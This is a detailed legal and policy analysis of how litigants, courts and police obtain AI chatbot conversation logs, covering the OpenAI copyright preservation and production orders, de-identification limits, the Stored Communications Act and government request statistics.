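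At a hearing on 27 May, Wang had already endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare two random samples, one of conversations it ordinarily kept and one that mixed those with conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The mixing makes any difference between kept and deleted conversations harder to detect. In the invented example, a sample of 100,000 kept conversations would include about three infringing ones, and a mixed sample of the same size would include about six, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of 100,000 deleted conversations would include about thirty. The News Plaintiffs' 2026 motion describes the results of the court-ordered comparison, but the results are redacted in the public version.

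### Which services were exempt

The May order refers to "all output log data" and lists no exceptions. But according to OpenAI's objection, Wang limited the order at the 27 May hearing to what the company had managed to preserve by then, which was text from consumer ChatGPT and the API.

OpenAI told users that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API endpoints with zero data retention were exempt. The News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI disclaimed "possession, custody, or control" of the Enterprise logs. That phrase is the American test for whether a party must produce a document, including one that someone else stores for it. With zero retention, there would normally be no stored conversation to preserve. The order therefore left large organisations that had negotiated better terms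 mostly unaffected, but individuals could no longer rely on deleting a chat to have it erased.

### How the order ended

OpenAI and the News Plaintiffs negotiated an end to the order. On 9 October 2025, the court approved their terms, which ended the ongoing obligation as of 26 September. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, where separate deletion rules apply.

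OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them small news sites. This hold applies wherever the request came from, so the European exception does not cover those accounts. The parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. A company with such a system can offer a narrower hold when an opponent asks a judge to stop all deletion. These controls also protect users, because OpenAI's claim that it could not pick out the relevant chats left the court to choose between preserving nearly everything and letting deletion continue.

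### How an order changes exposure

Under OpenAI's ordinary policy, a deleted chat can remain on its systems for up to 30 days. At any time, then, the company holds about 30 days' worth of deleted conversations, as the oldest leave and new ones arrive. A preservation order stops the oldest from leaving. If people delete at a steady rate, then after an order lasting *D* days:

stock of deleted conversations = 30 + *D* days' worth

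multiple of the usual stock = (30 + *D*) ÷ 30

Full compliance with the court's order for the 136 days from 13 May to 26 September 2025 would have left OpenAI with 166 days' worth of deleted conversations, about 5.5 times the usual 30. The same calculation applies to API logs, but not to chats that users never deleted, since OpenAI was keeping those anyway.

| Length of order | Stock with 30-day deletion | Stock with 7-day deletion |
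|---|---|---|
| No order | 30 days' worth | 7 days' worth |
| 136 days | 166 days' worth (5.5 times) | 143 days' worth (20 times) |
| 365 days | 395 days' worth (13 times) | 372 days' worth (53 times) |

A shorter retention period gives much less protection once a preservation order is in force. Cutting retention from 30 days to 7 normally reduces the logs a developer holds by 77%, but after a 136-day order the reduction is only 14%. A developer that gives up three weeks of useful monitoring data to limit its legal exposure may lose most of that protection in its first large lawsuit.

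The stock of stored conversations stays above normal after the order ends. OpenAI resumes deleting new conversations but still holds the 136 days' worth it segregated, alongside the usual 30 days' worth. The European exception reduces the total by an unknown amount. If a fifth of the segregated data came from the exempt countries, OpenAI would still hold about 4.6 times the usual stock.

The conversations at issue are roughly those that users deleted between mid-April and late August 2025. Chats deleted in April, before the preservation order existed, may still have been preserved. Nothing in the October order prevents another litigant or the police from seeking the same data.

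### The 2026 sanctions motion

The publishers soon accused OpenAI of failing to preserve what it should have, as Lidgett (2026) reported in January in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*. They wanted the court to hold OpenAI in contempt, according to MediaPost, and alleged that it had compressed logs into an unsearchable form on 24 occasions. Wang put off a decision in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

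On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs filed a much broader motion. They accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, destroying virtually all of its API logs, and continuing to delete after the May 2025 order. They also accuse it of concealing tools that could have searched the logs.

Rule 37(e) covers data that is lost and cannot be replaced, so it fits the deleted chats and API logs better than OpenAI's compressed archive. The compressed logs still exist, and OpenAI has described decompressing them as expensive rather than impossible.

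The publishers also allege in their motion that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order. They cite testimony from an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, which is partly redacted in the public version. This allegation is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, which the publishers signed and which refers to data tables OpenAI had created in response to the order. A narrower allegation, that OpenAI preserved some data but deleted other data it should have kept, would be consistent with both documents.

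Some of the alleged deletions affected a sample of 20 million conversations that OpenAI was preparing for the publishers. According to the motion, OpenAI replaced over a million selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers describe each group as 5% of the sample, although 731,402 is 3.7% of 20 million. Deletions before 26 September 2025 could breach the order, but later ones would usually be wrongful only if they breached the ordinary duty to preserve or another order.

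The allegation about search tools concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text from its training data. According to the motion, OpenAI had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed by June 2023, and later tested such datasets for regurgitation. But in May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism to search "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content.

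OpenAI may have a partial answer, because the Giraffe datasets and a second set of 10 million together make up less than 0.15% of the 60 billion records in its archive, and a tool that works on extracted text may be useless on compressed files. But Monaco's statement also covered logs that had already been decompressed, and 78 million conversations would seem to be a large dataset of such logs.

OpenAI's brief of 23 May 2025 disclosed that the company could search its most recent 30 days of conversations, and cited Monaco's declaration for this. The publishers therefore overstate another part of this allegation when they say that none of his declarations mentioned that ability.

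The publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their content before deleting or compressing the rest. If that was feasible, Wang could have ordered it instead of a hold covering nearly everyone's deleted chats. OpenAI built the Giraffe search tools to monitor its own models, and its opponents now cite them as proof that it could have preserved evidence more selectively.

The News Plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that its logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles to answer queries. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from disputing that finding, instruct the jury accordingly, and award them their costs. The finding would settle a central factual dispute in the case without a trial on it. To obtain it under Rule 37(e)'s harshest provision, they must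 show that OpenAI intended to deprive them of the data. They ask the court to infer this intent from the alleged misstatements, and cite a 2021 decision in which Stein held that intent may be inferred even when a party has a credible explanation for the loss.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its formal response in August, OpenAI called the sanctions motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's position as a defence of routine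 discovery practices.

OpenAI's running account of the case lists court orders as late as October 2026 but no ruling on the July motion. A company might leave an unfavourable decision off its own page, so this is only weak evidence that the motion is still pending.

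## What courts make developers hand over

An opponent who wants a preserved log must ask the developer for it and, if the developer refuses, persuade a judge to order its production. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the log must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, the judge considers how much is at stake, how much the log would help to resolve the dispute, each side's resources, which side already has the information, and whether the burden of producing the log outweighs the likely benefit.

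Developers can seldom withhold conversations by arguing that they are irrelevant, because a lawyer can connect almost any conversation to a lawsuit about what a model tells people. Arguing that the request is disproportionate is a better defence. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a case about a weight-loss app, a federal judge in New York refused to give the plaintiffs an unfiltered set of customers' chats and ordered the use of search terms to find the relevant ones.

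Magistrate Judge Wang has also limited access to logs in the OpenAI copyright litigation. In May 2025 she told the parties to investigate OpenAI's API logs through classifiers and other non-content information, to avoid privacy concerns, according to an objection OpenAI (2025) filed on 10 December. She also refused to make the Times hand over its staff's conversations with OpenAI's models. The publishers had called that request disproportionate, although it covered only 82,150 logs, as OpenAI (2025) noted in a November letter to the court. By then the publishers were asking for 20 million ChatGPT conversations with people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

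### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers requested chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them, because the conversations are compressed and only a few details of each, such as its date, remain searchable. The two sides therefore negotiated over a sample for OpenAI to decompress.

In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked Wang to order 120 million, and OpenAI objected that its engineering and computing costs would rise with every additional record. The publishers accepted 20 million in August, but reserved the right to ask for more.

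The publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their claims. The table applies that range to each proposal, with 95% margins of error for a random sample.

| Sample | Relevant conversations at 0.001% | Relevant conversations at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 (± 28) | 1,200 (± 68) |
| 120 million | 1,200 (± 68) | 7,200 (± 166) |
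| 1.4 billion | 14,000 (± 232) | 84,000 (± 568) |

A sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' articles overall, but it is less useful to a small publisher. A publisher whose work accounted for 5% of the relevant conversations could expect to find between 10 and 60 involving its work, too few to support confident claims about how its own readers behaved.

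The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and did not affect business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample also left out temporary and deleted chats. If so, OpenAI did not have to produce the deleted conversations it had to preserve in 2025.

### OpenAI's proposal to produce only the matches

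In October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the whole sample. OpenAI refused, and the publishers accused it of going back on an agreement. OpenAI denies there was one. It says the two sides had agreed on which conversations to prepare but had not yet discussed which ones the publishers would receive.

On 30 October OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations for those connected to the publishers' work and hand over only those. It would search by keyword and by n-gram matching, which finds runs of words that appear in both a conversation and an article. For the remaining conversations, more than 99.99% of the total, the parties would rely on classifiers that label each one by topic, so that nobody outside OpenAI would read the text.

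This would have exposed far fewer people's conversations. By the publishers' own estimate, they would have received around 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, plus false matches, instead of 20 million. Both sides also knew the techniques already, having used n-gram searches on OpenAI's training data.

N-gram matching can miss a close paraphrase, and publishers cannot check how many it missed without seeing the conversations it rejected. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that an offer to run the search and share the results also shifts control to the company that owns the tools. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation about its classifiers, so the publishers would have had to trust labels that nobody could fully explain to them.

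OpenAI's own defence created another difficulty by making unrelated conversations relevant to the case. OpenAI says its use of the articles was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work. Conversations about recipes or spreadsheets support that argument, so the publishers could reasonably ask to inspect them.

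### The orders to produce everything

Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. Wang wrote that the company had failed to explain why de-identification and the existing protective order were not enough to protect its users. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken an agreement.

Wang also cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, in which a California judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of 5 million records. OpenAI had relied on the same case to defend its sampling method, which uses Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen margin of error. Wang asked why the later production order should not guide her too. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to produce its whole sample, so the California court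 never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for complete conversations. That difference is real, although the outcome for Anthropic's users was much the same.

On 3 December, Wang refused to reconsider the order. She found every conversation in the sample relevant, because those that reproduced the publishers' work bore on their claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defences. She called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but thought that handing over the conversations would place a minimal burden on users and OpenAI. The next day she extended the order to the authors who are suing OpenAI as a class.

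By then OpenAI had spent months retrieving and de-identifying the sample, so most of the work of producing it was already done. In a footnote, Wang asked why the company would de-identify all 20 million conversations if it never meant to produce them, and wrote that neither of the explanations she could think of would "bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analysing their content. It cited a study of how people use ChatGPT, for which it de-identified a million messages even though none of the researchers was allowed to read them.

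District Judge Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI had argued that Wang ignored its less intrusive proposal, but Stein said it had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery. Another judge could still order a search-only production in a similar dispute, because Stein decided only that Wang had been free to reject one.

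OpenAI's main precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls involving hundreds of innocent people. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy. The callers did not know anyone was recording them, and the wiretaps might have been illegal, whereas users had voluntarily sent their conversations to OpenAI, which "retains [them] in the normal course of its business". A developer that stores conversations by default may therefore weaken the privacy argument against producing them.

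OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss. The Times had resisted producing its staff's chats, saying they contained sensitive content, and OpenAI said it could not fully remove such content from users' chats. One difference is that the Times claimed reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' sources and unpublished work. But ChatGPT users, unlike the Times, were not in court to defend their chats.

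### How much of the archive 20 million is

Secondary accounts disagree about the sample's share of OpenAI's archive. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts it at 0.5%. That would imply an archive of 4 billion conversations, too few to fit Wang's description of a reduction from "tens of billions" to 20 million.

share = 20 million ÷ size of the archive

The sample would be 0.2% of an archive of 10 billion conversations and 0.02% of one of 90 billion. With OpenAI's figure of more than 60 billion records, it would be about 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The sample's share of conversations from the two years it covers would be somewhat higher, because the 60 billion also include later conversations.

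### Whether the three safeguards protect users

Wang and Stein relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order. The smaller sample lowers the risk for any one user, though OpenAI called the reduction "cold comfort" to the people whose conversations remained. If OpenAI drew one conversation in 3,000 at random, someone with 100 stored conversations had about a 3% chance of having at least one in the sample. For someone with 1,000, the chance was 28%, but the chance of having two or more was only about 4.5%. The chance of two or more matters because a reader who could link several conversations from one person would learn far more than from a single conversation.

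De-identification is much less reliable on free text than on a form with separate boxes for name and address. OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. The company told the court that it does not aim to remove private information that is not directly identifying, such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code.

Details of this kind can identify someone when a reader combines them. Suppose that a user mentions being a pharmacist, having triplets and growing up in Norway, and that these describe one American adult in 800, one in 2,000 and one in 5,000. The numbers are invented. If the traits are independent, the number of people among 260 million adults expected to have all three is:

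260,000,000 ÷ 800 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.03

Someone who fits the description is therefore almost certainly the author. Software that searches for names and phone numbers would leave all three facts in place, and anyone who knew the family would recognise them at once.

OpenAI pointed to AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users. AOL had removed the names, but two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches alone. The AOL data was riskier than a random sample of conversations because AOL made it public and grouped each person's queries under a single number, which let the reporters read the woman's searches together. A random sample offers fewer such links, although one long conversation about a divorce or an illness might be enough to identify someone.

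Removing more text can destroy the evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation, in the sample it first produced on 15 December 2025. At a hearing in January, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery. The News Plaintiffs complain that even this version conceals many of their own names and web domains, which they need to find their articles.

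OpenAI told the publishers that the original redactions were "intentionally robust". It may have been trying to protect users after losing the argument over production, or to obstruct the publishers, as they allege. The redacted data would look the same in both cases. A developer that wants judges to trust its redaction tool would do better to test it on a small batch with its opponents before applying it to millions of conversations.

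The protective order gives some protection where de-identification fails, because an expert who recognises someone from the details, such as a pharmacist with triplets, cannot lawfully make that person's identity public. But the expert has still read the conversation. The appeals court in *Rajaratnam* likewise found a protective order insufficient because it would not prevent the initial disclosure to the other parties.

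Together, the safeguards make it unlikely that any particular user will be publicly exposed, but they do much less to protect users who did not want strangers to read their conversations.

### Another 88 million

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered" and anonymous. The number matches the 78 million conversations from Project Giraffe plus the second set of 10 million. With the original sample, the total is 108 million, about 0.18% of an archive of 60 billion.

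Bloomberg Law reported that these conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitated books and articles. They may therefore show more copying than a sample that includes later conversations, which makes them valuable to the publishers but a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves now. OpenAI had objected that they were unrepresentative and that producing them would be a huge burden. Wang said she would explain her reasons later, and left the parties to discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference.

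According to the publishers, OpenAI then told them in May that the larger dataset had been available since April 2025 on the computer it had set up for them to inspect its training data. The publishers say this "makes no sense" because OpenAI had spent months arguing that disclosure would violate users' privacy. If OpenAI is right about where the files were, its opponents had access to 78 million conversations for a year without either side's lawyers recognising them.

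Litigants can obtain internal datasets like these more easily than a raw archive. The developer has already extracted the text, removed identifying details and chosen conversations suitable for studying a known problem, so it has a weaker argument that producing the data is burdensome. Safety teams build many such collections. A plaintiff in a wrongful death case, for instance, would obviously request one assembled to study how a model responds to suicidal users.

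### When a litigant wants one person's chats

Most civil litigants would want one named person's chats, not millions of anonymous conversations. A company suing a former employee, or a spouse in a divorce, can try to get that person's chats from OpenAI with a civil subpoena.

The procedure OpenAI published in April 2026 makes this route slow. A request should identify the account, the product, the categories of records and the period it covers, and OpenAI may reject one that is too broad. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the litigant must serve OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, using methods valid under Irish law and, where they apply, EU service rules or the Hague Service Convention. OpenAI does promise to notify users, which gives them some chance to object that the people in the 20-million sample never had.

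Demanding the chats from the user who wrote them is usually easier, because the user is a party to the lawsuit and must produce relevant documents. OpenAI also steers litigants toward the user by insisting that they try ordinary discovery first. The provider becomes more important when the user has deleted the chats, has died or is lying about them.

Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post review from August that found chatbot logs cited in only 12 court cases over the previous two years, based on public records and local news stories. The true number is probably much higher, because police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they obtain, and local reporters attend only some hearings. The count combines criminal and civil cases and includes chats from any source, so it doesn't show how often developers supplied them.

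### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, may prevent a developer from answering a civil subpoena for the text of someone's chats. The Act bars certain companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. Its exceptions include user consent, emergencies and warrants, but not civil subpoenas. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court relied on the Act to stop Apple from subpoenaing an email provider for messages that might have revealed who leaked Apple's plans. The Act does allow a provider to give a private litigant data other than the contents of communications.

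A litigant who wants the text of messages held by a company covered by the Act therefore has to seek it through the user. A court can order the user to produce the messages or to consent to the company disclosing them.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed. Congress wrote it for email and for businesses that rented computing power, and it covers two kinds of service. One, an "electronic communication service," lets people send and receive messages. ChatGPT users send messages to OpenAI's software, not through OpenAI to another person. A court might decide that OpenAI is the intended recipient, and the Act would then give the user little protection because it allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.

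A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public, a description that seems to fit a chatbot better. But the Act protects that data only if the company is not authorized to access it for any other purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to review conversations for safety, and they train models on some of them. A litigant could argue that these uses put the conversations outside the Act. The developer could answer that checking for abuse is part of running the service, but that argument is weaker for training. If the litigant won, safety monitoring would remove a legal protection for users as well as create the records the litigant wants.

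OpenAI has not consistently relied on the Act. Its December 2025 brief against producing the 20 million conversations does not cite it, although a statutory ban would have been a stronger objection than asking the court to weigh privacy against relevance. The Act has no exception for de-identified text. OpenAI's subpoena procedure does not mention the Act either, and refers only to disclosing what "applicable laws" permit.

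### The Tumbler Ridge chats

OpenAI did invoke the Act in 2026, when the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a court to seal one user's chats, which were already part of the court file. The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. Survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI over the shooting.

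Courts decide whether to seal material separately from whether a developer must produce it. Parties normally exchange discovery material in private, but once someone files it with a court to support an argument, the public has a presumptive right to see it. A party that wants it sealed must then give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh this right. On 3 December 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI and Altman had not given such reasons, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

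Corley called a "blanket" sealing request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, but the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for secrecy. It had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing. Corley added that no person or institution in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. But people whom Van Rootselaar had discussed with ChatGPT might not have known that they appeared in sealed logs, which weakens this point.

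Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not need to decide that the Act could never apply. A developer might still persuade a judge by making the argument more fully, in response to a subpoena and before anyone has filed the chats in court. Until one does, litigants can quote her ruling whenever a developer cites the Act to withhold chats.

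None of the safeguards from the copyright litigation could have kept these chats private. The case depends on what one known person wrote, so taking a random sample or removing the person's name would not have helped. A protective order does little to keep evidence private when a party needs to cite it openly, so logs are harder to keep from the public when they matter more to the outcome of a case.

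Corley allowed only narrow redactions, covering conversations that contain "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, had requested these redactions. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove potentially sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She ordered the release of the remaining chats on 8 December and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for sealing the weapons conversations.

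## Demands from police, prosecutors and regulators

Police and regulators can demand a developer's logs without filing a lawsuit, and they often do so before anyone is charged. A judge can forbid the company from telling the user. Police usually ask for records about particular users, while regulators tend to ask for the company's records of how its safety systems worked.

### What each instrument can reach

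Suppose the former employer in the invented ChatGPT example hears about threats and calls the police before any attack. The table lists the instruments officers could use and the one regulators use most.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, an agency or a grand jury | Basic account details, such as name, email address and payment records |
| Court order | A judge, on specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation | More detailed account records, but not conversations |
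| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Conversations and uploaded files |
| Preservation request | The investigating agency | Nothing yet; it stops deletion for 90 days, renewable once at OpenAI |
| Emergency request | The company | Data it believes necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| Investigative subpoena or civil investigative demand | A regulator | The company's documents, written answers and testimony |

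A subpoena is the easiest legal demand to obtain. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena "without prior judicial oversight" (Oracle, 2026). OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a looser policy and asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*).

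Classifier scores may count as content under a statutory definition that Pfefferkorn quotes, which includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A label such as "planning violence" seems to meet that definition because it classifies a conversation by its meaning. If a court disagreed, officers could get the label with a court order and then cite it when applying for a warrant to read the conversation.

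A preservation request can delay the purge of a deleted chat by months. If OpenAI is due to purge the user's deleted questions on 31 March, a police request on 20 March would hold them until 18 June, and an extension would hold them until 16 September. Neither step requires a judge's review, but police still need a warrant to read the questions.

In an emergency, OpenAI has to decide quickly whether to believe the officer. It asks the agency to describe the danger, explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process and show how the data would help. An Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Except in emergencies, it will disclose nothing to Irish authorities without an order authorised by a judge, not even the account details that an American agency could get with a subpoena. Police elsewhere must usually go through their own government, although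 OpenAI sometimes accepts a foreign order directly.

### When users find out

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about government requests for their data unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data, which leaves them some time to hire a lawyer and object. OpenAI may also tell users about a preservation request, but does not promise to.

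A gag order, or nondisclosure order, bars the company from telling the user about a demand for their data, so only the company can challenge the demand. The Stored Communications Act lets a judge impose one if telling the user might endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee or lead to the destruction of evidence. OpenAI notifies the user after the order expires, but by then the police have the conversations.

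Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, asks whether OpenAI would contest a demand on behalf of a user who doesn't know about it, and whether the company has ever fought to lift a gag order. OpenAI's reports on government requests don't include the answer to either question or the number of gag orders it receives.

### The published counts

The table gives the number of requests each company received. The brackets show how many led to disclosure, and the percentage.

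| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 (18, 62%) | 8 (6, 75%) | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43, 75%) | 13 (10, 77%) | 1 (1, 100%) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146, 65%) | 75 (62, 83%) | 10 (1, 10%) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 (not stated) | 146 (not stated) | 28 (not stated) |
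| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7, 35%) | 2 (2, 100%) | 0 |

OpenAI has disclosed data more often in response to content requests than to non-content requests, possibly because a judge has usually already reviewed a content request. But its reports don't distinguish requests the company rejected from requests for which it had no data. A developer that deleted logs sooner might therefore have a lower disclosure rate even if it rejected no more requests.

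One request can cover several accounts. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. Police may later have obtained warrants for conversations from some of those 29.

Requests for OpenAI's data have grown faster than its user base. The company received 309 requests across the three types in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the following six months, an increase of 157%. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports 800 million weekly users in November 2025, and oracore.dev's *OpenAI's June 2026 push spans agents, payments, and legal heat* reports 1 billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app in May 2026. Because one figure is weekly and the other is monthly and covers only the app,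 comparing them gives only a rough idea of growth. But user growth alone would explain the increase in requests only if OpenAI had reached about 2 billion weekly users.

These requests are still rare. On those figures, OpenAI received about one content request for every 7 million users in the first half of 2026. Meta received 374,516 government requests in the first half of 2025, according to Voronoi, roughly 470 times OpenAI's total a year later. Pfefferkorn expects requests to AI companies to keep rising as investigators learn what the companies store.

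Even these small counts suggest that chats reach investigators much more often than they appear in court cases. OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests in six months, while The Washington Post's two-year review found 12 such cases. Some of the investigations behind those requests probably never produced a charge, and others may still be under seal.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models has led to more government requests. The rule began in June 2026, and as of the July update to Anthropic's transparency page, the latest report on those requests covered the second half of 2025.

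### What the counts leave out

US law restricts how precisely companies can report national security demands. These include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can obtain conversations, and national security letters, which can obtain limited information about a user's identity. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports them after a one-year delay, reported between 0 and 99 for 2024. Either company may have received none, but at the top of its range, OpenAI would have received more than three times as many national security demands as ordinary content requests.

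OpenAI handles civil subpoenas through a separate process, so they do not appear in the counts. The tables also omit demands served on someone else who holds a copy of the data, such as an employer with access to its staff's chats. Anthropic encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible, which may keep its count low.

The largest omission may be the information that OpenAI sends to the police on its own initiative. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It had received 146 content requests in the previous six months. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show whether referrals are increasing. These referrals are separate from the much larger number of child-abuse reports that providers must make by law.

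### Two warrants for chats

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came from an investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in the District of Maine. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with a site administrator the government had not identified, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses.

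The government used a warrant to ask OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the user who entered those prompts. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect.

Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes, so a misuse classifier would have had nothing to flag. Investigators could use the prompts' wording to identify an account, and for that they needed a stored copy of an ordinary conversation rather than a safety flag.

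The warrant is also relevant to the dispute in the copyright litigation over what OpenAI can search. If OpenAI found the account by searching for the text, the chats may have been from the most recent 30 days, which the company has said it can search. The public facts don't show that it could search its whole archive.

In the second case, Court Watch reported that the FBI obtained a warrant for the Grok prompts of a known suspect, who had allegedly used them to make over 200 sexual videos of a woman without her consent. He is also accused of harassing and threatening her husband. This warrant was more conventional because the FBI could specify whose records it wanted. The prompts were also direct evidence of the alleged conduct.

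### Searching by prompt or by flag

Investigators used the Maine warrant to identify a person from a prompt, but they sought only one user. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because the investigators had an unusual prompt and long, specific responses. A warrant based on a common prompt could expose many innocent people.

Suppose that one in 10 million ChatGPT users has asked how to open a particular model of safe. Among 800 million users, that is 80 people. If one of them is a burglar, the other 79 may be locksmiths, novelists or people who have forgotten a combination. Searching for the exact text of a long response narrows the results much further, because the model rarely words a long answer in exactly the same way twice.

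Google's experience suggests that such demands can multiply. Police began using geofence warrants, which asked it to identify every phone near a crime scene, and these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI developer would find it harder to make a similar change if it needs readable conversations to detect misuse.

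Google has also resisted demands based on search terms. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters. Someone had planted pipe bombs there on the eve of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation but called this one "grossly overbroad".

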